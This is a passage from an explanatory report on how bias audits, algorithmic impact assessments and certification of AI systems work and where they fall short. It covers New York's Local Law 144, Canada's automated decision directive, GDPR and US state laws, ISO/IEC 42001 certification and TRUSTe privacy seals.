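Filippi and colleagues suggest two replacements, both of which use every possible cut-off. One is the average impact ratio across all cut-offs. The other is the share of cut-offs at which the ratio is at least 0.8. In the table's example, if the members of the two groups are spread evenly within each band, group B's ratio stays below 0.8 until the employer passes about 70 of the 200 applicants, so it reaches 0.8 at only about 65% of cut-offs. They tentatively require 80%, so the tool would fail.

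Auditors could also calculate the ratio at the employer's real cut-off, and the proposed measures can be weighted to do that. But the city lets an auditor pool data from several employers that use the same tool, and those employers may set different cut-offs. If they do, the pooled report can't show how each employer treats its applicants.

### Eighteen reports from 391 employers

About four months after enforcement began, 155 Cornell University students acted as job seekers and looked for the audits. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer's website and job-site profiles. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) reports that the students checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted a report.

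Those low numbers do not show how many employers broke the law. The 18 reports would mean 90% compliance if 20 of the 391 employers used a covered tool, but 6% if 300 did. Nobody outside the companies knows the true number, because each employer judges for itself how heavily it relies on its software. Two employers can use the same model and disagree about whether the law covers it, and applicants have no formal way to challenge either employer's decision.

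Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that a missing report proves neither compliance nor a violation. The employer may use no such tool, may never have heard of the law, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may also have posted the report where the students could not find it, or be withholding a bad one. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One employer posted an audit with a long disclaimer saying the law did not cover its tool.

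The sample was mostly employers that recruit Cornell graduates, so it may not represent shops, warehouses or restaurants. The students also did not submit applications, so they would have missed notices sent only to applicants. Still, researchers in a related interview study could identify only around 20 employers in the city that had completed and published an audit, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body whose staff took part in that study.

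### Suspicions of selective publication

The reports that the students found were very favourable, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Wright and colleagues suspect that employers with bad results kept them private, though they acknowledge that they cannot prove this from their data.

*Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) concludes that the law failed to create an effective auditing regime, based partly on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners involved with it. Auditors said they had trouble getting the data they needed and worried that the law's vagueness would let dishonest companies choose flattering data or comply in form only. Some said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. Several said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. These are recollections from people who sell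 audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement, but they had little reason to make up clients who withheld audits.

The students' search also missed a report because the employer had taken it down before the study began. An archived copy shows ratios below 0.8 in two demographic areas. The employer did not reply to the researchers, and it may have removed the report because it had stopped using the tool in New York.

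An employer that pays for an audit and then hides it may be making a sensible calculation. The maximum fine is $547,500 a year, at $1,500 a day, and the city is unlikely to impose that much. Posting a ratio of 0.75 could give a federal investigator or a rejected applicant's lawyer the evidence for a much costlier case. Local Law 144 has no safe harbour, a provision that would shield employers from some of this liability if they completed and published the audit.

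Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every published audit they could find up to November 2024 for *Auditing the Audits*, a later and larger study. Of the 116 audits they found in 44 reports, 53% had at least one ratio below 0.8. In the students' sample only 2.3% of ratios were low, but a full audit can report 23 ratios. If low ratios fell at random at that rate, about four in ten audits of that size would include at least one, so the two studies conflict less than they seem to. Still, many employers published results a lawyer could use against them. Fear of lawsuits can't have stopped every employer with low ratios from publishing, although it may have stopped those with the worst results.

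### What the published audits leave out

Gerchick and colleagues, led by a researcher at the American Civil Liberties Union, also found that the published ratios are often unreliable. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex. The city requires auditors to report how many people are left out for this reason, and forbids them from using software to guess race or sex.

Missing demographic data can change the result. Suppose a tool selects 40% of men and 80 of 200 women, also 40%, so the ratio is 1.0. Another 100 applicants did not state their sex. If all of them were women whom the tool rejected, it selected 80 of 300 women, or 27%, and the ratio falls to 0.67. Gerchick and colleagues applied this worst case to the audits that disclosed how much data was missing, and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The worst case is unlikely because it assumes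 that everyone with missing data belongs to the same group. When the researchers instead assumed that these applicants resembled the rest, the share of ratios below 0.8 was 28%.

An auditor may leave a group out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, provided the summary gives the reason and the group's numbers. In the students' sample, employers omitted a fifth of the ratios for this reason, mostly for Indigenous groups. The exclusion is statistically justified, since a ratio based on four people means little, but it leaves out people the law is supposed to protect. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) recommend abolishing the exclusion. They work for Eticas, which sells auditing software. They also suspect, from the population figures in some audits, that the data did not come from New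 York.

About one in six reports used test data, which the city allows when an employer has too few real records. Gerchick and colleagues found auditors who had produced applicants' scores with a random-number function, so nothing could be learned about the tool from those tests. Some auditors also misapplied the formula. The rules require dividing by the highest group's rate, so no ratio can be above 1, but 54% of the audits had at least one that was. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even though most applicants' demographic data was missing, and the researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed anyone.

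### One problem or seventeen

A regulator could have caught many of these faults by reading the reports. In a December 2025 review, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city's department had checked 32 companies' posted audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

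The difference between one and 17 shows how poorly the city checked, but it is little help in estimating how many New York employers break the law. Timko and Schmidt point out in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that all 32 companies came from lists of published audits that Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled. The department's sample therefore included only employers that had posted something and left out those that ignored the law entirely.

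Complaints should have exposed some of the others, but 75% of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made to 311, the city's telephone line for public services, never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer. In June 2025, the department's commissioner at the time had told the City Council that there had not been a significant number of complaints. Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, also said that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources for the law, and took an "education-first approach". Because most test calls did not reach the department, the low number of complaints is weak evidence that employers were complying.

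### What changed in 2026

The city agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm, DCI Consulting, carries out these audits, report that the department promised to route and track complaints properly, train its staff, consult the technology office and monitor whether employers renew their audits each year. It declined to examine why complaints were so rare, set up a process for finding violators without a complaint, or fully investigate the potential violations the state had identified. It said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and cited limited resources. The promised changes should therefore help most when an applicant already knows enough to complain.

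The department has since become more active in general. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to clients, describes a new commissioner, Sam Levine, formerly of the Federal Trade Commission, and more money and staff. But the AI rule the department proposed in October concerns customer-service chatbots. It would make businesses disclose the chatbots and let customers speak to a person (Sundaram, 2026, *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*). In August, a legal briefing on the hiring law by Cunningham and Witt (2026) still presented the Comptroller's audit as the development employers should know about.

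Federal changes may affect the law more. The law firm NT Lakis reports that the Justice Department concluded in June 2026 that the guidelines containing the four-fifths rule conflict with federal employment law, and that the government's personnel office dropped them from its regulations on 31 July. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the law against job discrimination, plans to rescind its version too, with a projected effective date of January 2027, according to the National Law Review. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review.

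Local Law 144 also takes its sex and race categories from a federal form on which large employers report the make-up of their workforce. The EEOC (2026) proposed in July to abolish the form, and Associated Press' *US civil rights agency drops 60-year-old requirement* (2026) reports that the agency voted on 8 December to drop the requirement. Unless the city amends its law, auditors will be using categories defined by a federal requirement that no longer exists.

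### A missing limit or missing enforcement

Some critics blame the law's poor record on its lack of a limit. Wright and colleagues suggest a minimum impact ratio, even an arbitrary one, because the current law can make it safer for an employer to hide a bad result than to fix the tool. Another explanation is that the law covers too few employers and the city barely enforces it, so most employers never have a result to act on.

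Narrow scope and weak enforcement seem to explain the shortage of reports better. Before anyone calculates a ratio, an employer can give the tool's score slightly less weight and declare itself exempt, and until now the city has rarely checked. Adding a limit without closing this loophole could even reduce the number of audits, because employers that expected to fail would have another reason to use it. Coglianese and Lazer's model, in which firms avoid looking for problems they would have to fix, predicts the same response.

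Enforcement alone, however, would give New York more reports without requiring any employer to change its tool. Publication might create pressure to change, if applicants avoided biased employers and employers demanded better software. There is a little evidence of some effect, since one employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using such tools for New York jobs, though it still used them elsewhere. That reduces software bias in the city, but applicants gain only if the recruiters who replace the software are fairer, and the law does not require anyone to measure that.

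Following the tools with low published ratios would be the most direct way to separate the two explanations. If those ratios rise in later years, or employers drop the tools, publication can work without a limit and the main problem is that too few employers publish. If the ratios stay low, enforcing publication more strictly won't be enough. Gerchick and colleagues could match only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023 with a successor from 2024. Some of the new reports appeared to reuse data from the same period, and the reports often did not show whether the vendor had changed the tool. A public register with version numbers and consistent data would make the comparison possible.

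The city could also inspect a random sample of employers, including those that have posted nothing. If many had unpublished audits with low ratios, this would support the suspicion that employers publish selectively, and a limit combined with a safe harbour might get those results published. If most had never commissioned an audit, the city would do better to widen the definition of a covered tool and check who uses one. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino make a similar proposal, in which regulators would re-examine a small share of audited systems in depth, but their sample would leave out employers that never had an audit.

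Federal agencies' retreat from the four-fifths rule provides a rougher test of whether employers have been hiding audits because they fear the rule. If they have, more of them should publish as the agencies abandon it. If the number of published reports hardly changes, indifference and weak enforcement become more likely explanations. The result will be hard to interpret, because rejected applicants can still sue and the city's department is changing its own approach at the same time.

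## Impact assessments and what they oblige anyone to do

New York's law requires employers to publish measurements of a tool that already exists, whereas an impact assessment is done earlier, while a system is still easy to change. Canada's federal government has required these assessments for its own new automated decision systems since April 2020. The requirement is in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, an internal policy that binds departments but is not an act of Parliament. The Treasury Board is the cabinet committee that oversees federal spending and administration.

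### Whether an assessment is due

A department first decides whether the directive covers its system, which it does if the system makes or supports an administrative decision. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* describes this as any decision that could affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. The directive's scope is broader than New York's definition because it includes systems that only assist an official, however little weight the official gives them.

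Still, the department makes this judgement about itself. Borthwick (2021) reported in *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* that the defence department had skipped an assessment. The directive also exempts systems in test environments, which gives a department some reason to keep calling a system a pilot.

A late assessment can have as little effect as no assessment. Canadian departments should complete their assessments at the start of the design phase and again before launch. The Scottish Government's *Impact assessment in governments*, a review of research on many kinds of assessment, cites several studies in which officials assessed a policy only after making the key decisions. In one study, some health assessments finished too late for the results to reach decision-makers.

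### Describing the system and the people it affects

The project team then describes the system, and may depend on a vendor for the details. A description can be accurate but too general to show how the system might fail. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) examined a completed Canadian assessment of a tool that reads employee reviews, and found little discussion of why the tool might have undesirable effects. The assessment did not record how the designers expected the tool to behave or how they had trained it, so nobody could later compare their expectations with the results. The Canadian government has since added more detailed questions about systems, algorithms and impacts, according to its *Progress on AI in government*.

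Next, the team lists the people affected and the ways the system could harm them. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, 2021) argues that the "impacts" in such a list are constructed proxies for harms. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of the paper gives the example of a face-recognition company that promises its accuracy will differ by no more than 10% between young Black women and older white men. The company can measure that gap and keep its promise, but the figure does not capture what repeated misidentification does to a person, or even the money they lose.

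The people affected could correct the list if the team asked them. In *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, Young and Kneese (2025) write about a community-based assessment of a computer-vision pilot in San José, California. They ask who pays for such work and how organisations respond to the evidence.

*Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023) reports preliminary evidence that completing an impact assessment changed students' views of an AI system's risks. Researchers gave 38 students roles such as product manager and had them complete one of three templates, including Canada's, for an imaginary generative AI system. Unlike a real project team, the students had no launch date to meet.

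### From questionnaire to impact level

Canadian departments rate their own systems with an online questionnaire, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The current version has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about safeguards, worth up to 77. A department that earns at least 80% of the safeguard points has its risk score cut by 15%. The tool then converts the score to a percentage of the maximum. Up to 25% is Level I (little or no impact), 26–50% is Level II (moderate), 51–75% is Level III (high) and 76–100% is Level IV (very high).

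Suppose a department plans a system that picks benefit claims for fraud checks, and its answers earn 90 risk points and 61 safeguard points. Small changes in those answers move the system down a level:

| Answers | Risk points | Safeguard points | Score after any deduction | Share of 169 | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Original answers** | 90 | 61 | 90 | 53% | III |
| **One more safeguard point** | 90 | 62 | 76.5 | 45% | II |
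| **"Unknown" on questions that had earned six risk points** | 84 | 61 | 84 | 50% | II |

The last row is possible because the Secretariat tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. A department that has not looked into a risk can therefore score better than one that looked and found a problem.

The safeguard points have a similar weakness. Consultation is worth 10 of the 77 points, so a department could consult nobody and still get the deduction by earning 62 of the other 67. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* also criticised the 2023 version of the questions for asking only whether the department had documented processes for handling unexpected impacts. Departments should have evidence ready for their answers, but they produce it only if someone requests it.

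Adding up points can also hide a severe harm. The section on impacts, which covers rights, health, income and how easily a decision can be reversed, is worth 52 points. A system that scored all 52 and none elsewhere would have a total score of 31% and be rated Level II. No real system would score zero on everything else, but the example shows how much low scores on data or project details can offset a high score on harm. The World Privacy Forum (2024), a privacy research group, warned more generally that such scores can create their own risks when people make errors or misread them.

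### What the level requires

The level determines the department's further duties. These are some of them as they stood in the directive's 2023 text:

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Expert review** | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| **Final decision** | System may decide alone | System may decide alone | A human must decide | A human must decide |
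| **Approval to operate** | None | None | Deputy head of the department | Treasury Board |

The government amended the directive in June 2025 to strengthen senior officials' accountability and the rules on testing, but the type of expert review and the extent of human involvement still depend on the level. Because of the deduction, a department that plans some safeguards can therefore be excused from others. In the fraud-check example, one extra point for safeguards could remove the requirement that a person make the final decision.

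Requiring a human to make the decision limits how a department may use its system. Most of the other duties are procedural. The department must develop processes to test for bias and monitor outcomes, but the directive sets no error rate or gap between groups at which the department must switch the system off.

One system identifies employment-insurance claims for which a recalculation would change nothing, so that officers can concentrate on others. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* give it 30 points on an older version of the questionnaire, which placed it at Level I. One safeguard is that officers will recalculate a claim if the claimant inquires about it. But Level I requires no notice to claimants, so someone whose claim the system has wrongly set aside may have no reason to inquire. Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability* (2023) lists redress for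 harm among ten components of assessment processes, but here redress depends on the claimant suspecting an error.

### Sign-off, publication and review

The senior official who runs the programme, usually an assistant deputy minister, is also responsible for completing its assessment. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, the department picks the experts where the directive requires expert review, and may hire a vendor for the job. Under the 2023 text, nobody had to approve a Level II system before it began operating, so an official could answer the questionnaire, choose the reviewer and launch the system.

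The department must publish the final assessment before the system goes live. Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat staff proposed this deadline during a 2022 review, along with a duty to publish at least a summary of the expert review, and the 2023 text includes both. Publishing the assessment before launch gives outsiders a chance to object, though by then the department has built the system.

After launch, the department must review the assessment on a schedule it chooses and whenever the system's functions or scope change. If it doesn't, the Treasury Board can impose whatever measures it considers appropriate among those the Financial Administration Act allows. The directive sets no fixed penalty for launching a system without an assessment.

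### How many assessments departments have published

Departments were slow to publish assessments. When Borthwick wrote in February 2021, the only published one was the Treasury Board's own. In April 2024, CTV News' *Federal government used AI in hundreds of initiatives, new research database shows* reported 18, while researchers had found 303 automated tools in the federal government. The World Privacy Forum counted 22 assessments that August.

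The gap between 18 and 303 doesn't show how many required assessments are missing, because nobody outside government knows how many of the tools needed one. The count of New York's audit reports has the same flaw. The government's first public register of its AI systems, released in November 2025, gives a partial indication. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries, from 42 federal bodies. Only 39% of the systems (about 160) were in production, and 86% were for internal use. Many of these are chatbots or search tools that make no decision about anyone.

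An internal tool can still affect the public. One on the register helps officers review employers' applications to hire foreign workers by highlighting details in them. Das and colleagues found that the entries rarely explained how staff learn to interpret such a tool's output or recognise its mistakes, and they warn of "visibility without contestability". The register would be more useful for checking compliance if each entry linked to the system's assessment or gave the department's reason for not doing one.

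The published assessments also vary in quality. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* found that they were better when people from several disciplines worked on them, whereas IT departments had written the early ones. Nearly half of the published assessments came from the immigration department, so they reveal much more about visa processing than about the rest of the government.

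### A duty to study and a duty to consult

Impact assessments were used in other fields long before they were applied to AI. The US National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 requires federal agencies to study the effects of major actions before taking them. The U.S. Supreme Court considered the limits of that duty in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), a case about a proposed ski resort in Washington State that threatened a herd of mule deer. The Forest Service had studied the proposal, and an appeals court had held that the act obliged agencies to reduce the harm they identified. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that an agency must discuss possible safeguards in reasonable detail but need not adopt any. It said the act prohibits only "uninformed" decisions, so the Service could have issued the permit even if it expected the resort to wipe out the herd.

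Unlike Canada's directive, the act still lets opponents challenge an inadequate study in court and delay the project. The Supreme Court weakened this power in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), when it told judges to defer substantially to agencies on what their studies cover. It is also hard to tell how much such delays achieve. The ski resort never opened, but HistoryLink, an online encyclopedia of the state's history, attributes that to financial and logistical problems.

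EU data protection law goes further by bringing in a regulator. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation must carry out a data protection impact assessment before it uses personal data in a way that is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk. It must describe what it will do with the data, explain why that is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks and set out its safeguards. If a high risk would remain despite the safeguards, it must consult the national data protection authority before starting. An authority that thinks the plan would break the law has up to eight weeks, or 14 in complex cases, to give written advice, and it can ban the use of the data. A company that skips the assessment or the consultation can be fined up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

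The organisation rates the remaining risk itself, which is the weak point. If the retailer with the CV-screening tool operated in France, it could write that a recruiter will reread a sample of rejected CVs, rate the remaining risk as moderate and never contact the regulator, even though regulators can stop a project under the GDPR. The retailer would not have to publish the assessment either, so applicants could not dispute the rating. A Canadian department's assessment is public, but no outside regulator has to approve it. LexisNexis' *EU GDPR* notes that the European Commission's "Digital Omnibus" proposals of November 2025 would change parts of the European rules. The EU AI Act adds a separate assessment of fundamental rights for some uses of high-risk AI.

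### What companies do with the duty

In *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021), the legal scholar Andrew Selbst asks what will happen inside technology companies when the law requires them to do impact assessments. He writes that such laws are meant to make companies consider harms early enough to prevent them, and to leave a record from which regulators can learn to write better rules.

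Only the company knows enough about its system to do the assessment, so the law has to give it discretion and count on its cooperation. The company will use that discretion according to its existing incentives. Its lawyers want to avoid liability, and a frank list of foreseeable harms could help someone sue. Its managers want to ship the product. Selbst draws on research that found many employers responded to civil rights law by adopting policies and offices that looked like compliance, and that courts gradually came to accept these as evidence of compliance. Adopting such measures without changing the conduct the law targets is known as symbolic compliance.

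Selbst therefore expects the first aim to be difficult in the short term but is more hopeful about the second, because a regulator can learn how companies make decisions even from half-hearted assessments. Canada provides some support for this, since the government has repeatedly revised its directive and questionnaire, partly in response to outside criticism. But the Secretariat there oversees both the rules and the departments that follow them, and can read every published assessment, while a regulator of private companies can't learn from assessments that the companies don't share.

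### California keeps assessments and Colorado drops them

California's privacy agency adopted regulations in 2025 that require businesses to assess the risks of certain uses of personal data. Sourcepoint's *California CPPA Adopts Final ADMT Regulations as Netherlands Issues Human Intervention Guidance* notes that these assessments apply beyond automated decision-making. The regulations took effect on 1 January 2026. A business must assess new risky uses before starting them, and has until the end of 2027 to assess those already under way. Beginning in April 2028, it must report to the agency which assessments it has done, but it has to hand over the full documents only on request.

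An earlier draft would have prohibited a business from using the data if the risks to people's privacy outweighed the benefits. The final version describes restricting or prohibiting such uses as the goal of the assessment. That change turned a vague but substantive duty into a procedural one.

Colorado's original AI law, passed in May 2024, required companies that built or used high-risk AI to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination. Companies that used it also had to run risk-management programmes and complete annual impact assessments. A company that skipped its assessment would have broken the law, and one that found a problem and ignored it would have had trouble showing that it took reasonable care.

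The law never took effect. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* reports that the start date was pushed back from February to 30 June 2026, that the law drew a federal lawsuit and heavy criticism from industry, and that the state's attorney general then said he would not enforce it that summer. On 14 May the governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, the new law drops the duty of care and the annual assessments. It keeps duties of transparency, disclosure and record-keeping, which only the attorney general can enforce, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

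According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026), the new law applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by x.AI, Elon Musk's AI company, delays it. A retailer in Colorado will then have to tell job applicants that it uses AI to help make hiring decisions, but it won't have to assess beforehand whether the tool treats women fairly. The repeal also means that Colorado won't provide evidence on whether a duty of care makes companies take their assessments seriously.

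### The case for assessments over audits

Part of the software industry wants lawmakers to require impact assessments. In a letter dated 25 August 2026, the Business Software Alliance, a trade association whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI and Workday, opposed SB 813, a California bill that would register private AI auditors. BSA (2026) objected to the bill's plan for choosing auditors and argued that companies with high-risk AI should instead have to run risk-management programmes and complete impact assessments. It said companies can readily adapt these tools to AI because they are already common in fields such as privacy, whereas methods for auditing AI are still developing. Colorado had repealed a requirement for both measures three months earlier.

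The argument has some force, because a company can assess a system before anyone outside has seen it and knows more about it than an outside auditor does. BSA is also right that California has not yet decided which uses of AI need outside verification or what an audit should cover.

But the company that writes the assessment benefits from a low risk rating and, as Canada's scoring shows, can often get one through small choices that a reader would struggle to spot. BSA says assessments demonstrate that a product's design accounts for its potential risks, but its letter proposes no outside check on their accuracy. The immaturity of audit methods also does little to support BSA's position, because a company's staff can't assess a risk that nobody can reliably measure, and an auditor could repeat any measurement the staff can make.

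A state can also use impact assessments and audits together. An auditor with the retailer's logs could check whether the CV tool had marked down applicants with career breaks, a risk raised in the assessment, and whether a recruiter had reread any rejected CVs, as promised in the assessment.

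## Certification, and when a certificate can be believed

A retailer choosing a CV-screening tool may look for a certificate because that is quicker than reading the vendor's impact assessment or paying for an audit. The best-known AI certificate is based on ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The standard sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, objectives and processes through which an organisation develops, provides or uses AI.

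### From application to renewal

The company first writes a scope statement naming the parts of the business, products and AI systems the certificate will cover. It then assesses their risks and impacts, puts controls in place and audits itself, according to *ISO 42001*, a guide by the compliance vendor DataGuard. The standard lists 38 controls, but the company decides which apply based on its own risk assessment. *ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management System*, a page by the certifier NSF, says the controls address matters such as bias, transparency and data governance.

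The certifier reads the application to work out what expertise its auditors need and how long the audit will take. In stage one the auditors review documents, and in stage two they check whether staff do what the documents say. AI CERTs, a training company, advises running the management system for at least three months beforehand so that there are records to examine. At the CV vendor, the auditors might read in stage one that staff must investigate any impact ratio below 0.80, then ask in stage two for records of those investigations.

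Suppose the women's ratio has been 0.70 for six months and nobody has investigated. The auditors would record a non-conformity, meaning a failure to meet a requirement. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general rules for certifiers of management systems, the certifier can grant a certificate only after the vendor has corrected any major non-conformity and the certifier has verified the correction. For a minor one, an acceptable plan to correct it is enough. Because the vendor's failure here was that it did not investigate, it could correct the non-conformity by investigating and writing down an explanation, and still leave the ratio at 0.70. If its policy had only promised to "monitor" ratios, the auditors might have found nothing to correct.

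Someone who did not take part in the audit then decides whether to grant the certificate. A certificate normally runs for three years, with a shorter surveillance audit each year and a full re-certification at the end. The certifier can suspend or withdraw the certificate in the meantime, or narrow its scope.

### Who checks the certifier

In July 2025, ISO published ISO/IEC 42006, a standard for the bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001 (ISO, 2025). Its final draft (ISO, 2025) bars certifiers from advising their certification clients on managing AI or doing their internal audits, even under another name. A certifier may still check beforehand whether a client is ready. BSI, a large British certifier, sells a "pre-certification assessment" that it describes as voluntary and advisory (BSI, 2025). If such an assessment recommended particular fixes, the certifier would later be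 judging its own advice.

The draft also requires the audit team to understand AI, the relevant law and the client's line of business, though no single auditor has to know all of it. The certifier decides how deep that knowledge must be, so two certifiers could follow the same rule and send very different teams to the CV vendor.

An accreditation body checks whether certifiers meet these rules. In the United States this is the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB), and in Britain it is the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS). ANAB's *ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems* lists 42006 among the requirements for certifiers. ANAB publishes the names of applicants so that outsiders can comment, and its *Management Systems Certification Bodies Directory* shows which certifiers it has suspended or removed. The retailer can find out in a few minutes whether the body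 that certified the vendor is accredited.

A buyer should check whether a certifier is accredited, because certifiers can operate without accreditation. When BSI won its British accreditation, its announcement, *BSI first to gain UKAS and RvA accreditation to certify ISO/IEC 42001*, described concern about a "wild west" of unaccredited AI auditors. BSI gains if buyers share that concern, but unaccredited auditors can indeed enter the market freely. Accreditation also began before there were AI-specific rules for certifiers. ANAB opened its programme in January 2024, as ANSI's *ISO/IEC 42001 AI Management Systems* records, a year and a half before ISO published those rules as ISO/IEC 42006.

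Accreditors recognise one another's work through an international arrangement. Since 1 January 2026 a single organisation, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated, has run it in place of two older bodies, the IAF and its counterpart for laboratories (IAF, 2026). UKAS describes the principle as "accredited once, accepted everywhere", and it spares companies from repeating audits in every country. But a buyer who accepts any accredited certificate can count only on the rigour of the least demanding accreditor in the arrangement.

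### What an AI company's certificate covers

Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained ISO/IEC 42001 certification. Amazon Web Services had announced the same certification two months earlier for four services, including Bedrock, which gives customers access to models from several developers. In both cases the certifier assessed how the company manages its AI, not whether a particular model is safe.

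A certificate may not cover the product on sale. MasterControl, which sells quality-management software to life-science companies, became certified in July 2025. In January 2026 it launched a tool for analysing operating procedures, built on a platform that its chief technology officer described as "developed in alignment with ISO 42001 standards". Aguardic, a software vendor, points out that this isn't the same as being certified, and that the new tool may fall outside the certificate's scope. A buyer would have to read the scope statement to find out.

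*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) argues that an organisation can meet ISO standards while using a system that is biased or unsafe in a particular setting. Supporters of ISO/IEC 42001 don't really deny this. AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* explains that the standard deals mainly with organisational practices, whereas laws such as the EU AI Act deal with individual systems. Products can be certified, and the draft of ISO/IEC 42006 allows a product scheme to reuse a 42001 certificate, but the scheme would need its own criteria for the product.

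BSI's brochure says certification signals adherence to "the highest standards of ethical and responsible AI use". The standard doesn't define any such level, so a buyer who takes the phrase literally is relying on a claim the auditors did not test.

A management certificate can still be useful because the retailer will receive new versions of the tool for years, and a vendor that keeps records and investigates complaints is more likely to notice when one goes wrong. But the certificate is good evidence that a vendor does these things only if vendors that don't would have trouble getting it.

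### How much a pass should change a buyer's mind

Suppose 1,000 vendors apply for certification and 700 of them are sound, meaning that they do what the buyer hopes the certificate stands for. Before seeing any certificate, the buyer should put the chance that a given applicant is sound at 70%. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the chance after a pass:

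P(sound | certified) = P(certified | sound) × P(sound) ÷ P(certified)

Two hypothetical certifiers each pass 95% of sound applicants, but the strict one passes 10% of unsound applicants and the lenient one passes 80%.

| | Strict certifier | Lenient certifier |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound applicants who pass** | 665 of 700 | 665 of 700 |
| **Unsound applicants who pass** | 30 of 300 | 240 of 300 |
| **Share of certified applicants who are sound** | 665 of 695 (96%) | 665 of 905 (73%) |

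The strict certifier's approval removes most of the buyer's doubt. The lenient certifier's approval raises the chance that a vendor is sound by only three percentage points, although both certifiers treat sound vendors the same way. A certifier's value to the buyer therefore comes mostly from rejecting unsound applicants. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman 2009) derives the general condition that a certificate should raise a buyer's confidence only if sound applicants are more likely than unsound ones to get it.

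The calculation assumes that applicants resemble the market as a whole, but they may not, because a vendor with a doubtful reputation has more to gain from a seal. Economists call this adverse selection. If 70% of all vendors are sound but only 40% of applicants are, a vendor approved by the lenient certifier has a 44% chance of being sound. A buyer would do better picking at random from the whole market, where the chance is 70%. A vendor approved by the strict certifier would still have an 86% chance of being sound.

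### TRUSTe's privacy seals

Edelman, then at Harvard Business School, looked for this effect among websites that displayed a seal from TRUSTe, which certified sites' privacy practices for a fee. Shoppers could not see what a site would do with their details, and TRUSTe relied largely on what sites reported about themselves. Edelman had better information from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites automatically. Its software entered a different email address into each form it found and counted the messages that followed. It also installed the programs that sites offered and scanned them for spyware.

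Edelman compared certified and uncertified sites among about half a million of the most visited websites, using TRUSTe's membership list from January 2006. Of the 924 certified sites, 50 (5.4%) failed SiteAdvisor's tests. Of the 528,457 uncertified sites, 2.5% failed. Certified sites were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy. TRUSTe's members included Direct Revenue, which made advertising software known for installing itself without consent and disguising itself as a printer driver to avoid removal.

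One possible explanation is that TRUSTe's members ran more complicated sites, which have more ways to fail a test. When Edelman repeated the comparison using only sites with sign-up forms or downloads, the gap narrowed but remained statistically significant.

The seal also seems to have become less reliable over time. None of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 later proved untrustworthy, compared with 1.8% of 1,467 members in January 2000 and 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. The 2006 figure is below 5.4% because it covers all members, not only the most visited sites. Edelman had no test results from the 1990s and judged past members by their recent behaviour, so the trend is less certain than the 2006 comparison. A plausible explanation is that respectable founding members gave the seal its reputation, worse companies then paid to benefit from it, and the seal stayed profitable because consumers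 were slow to notice.

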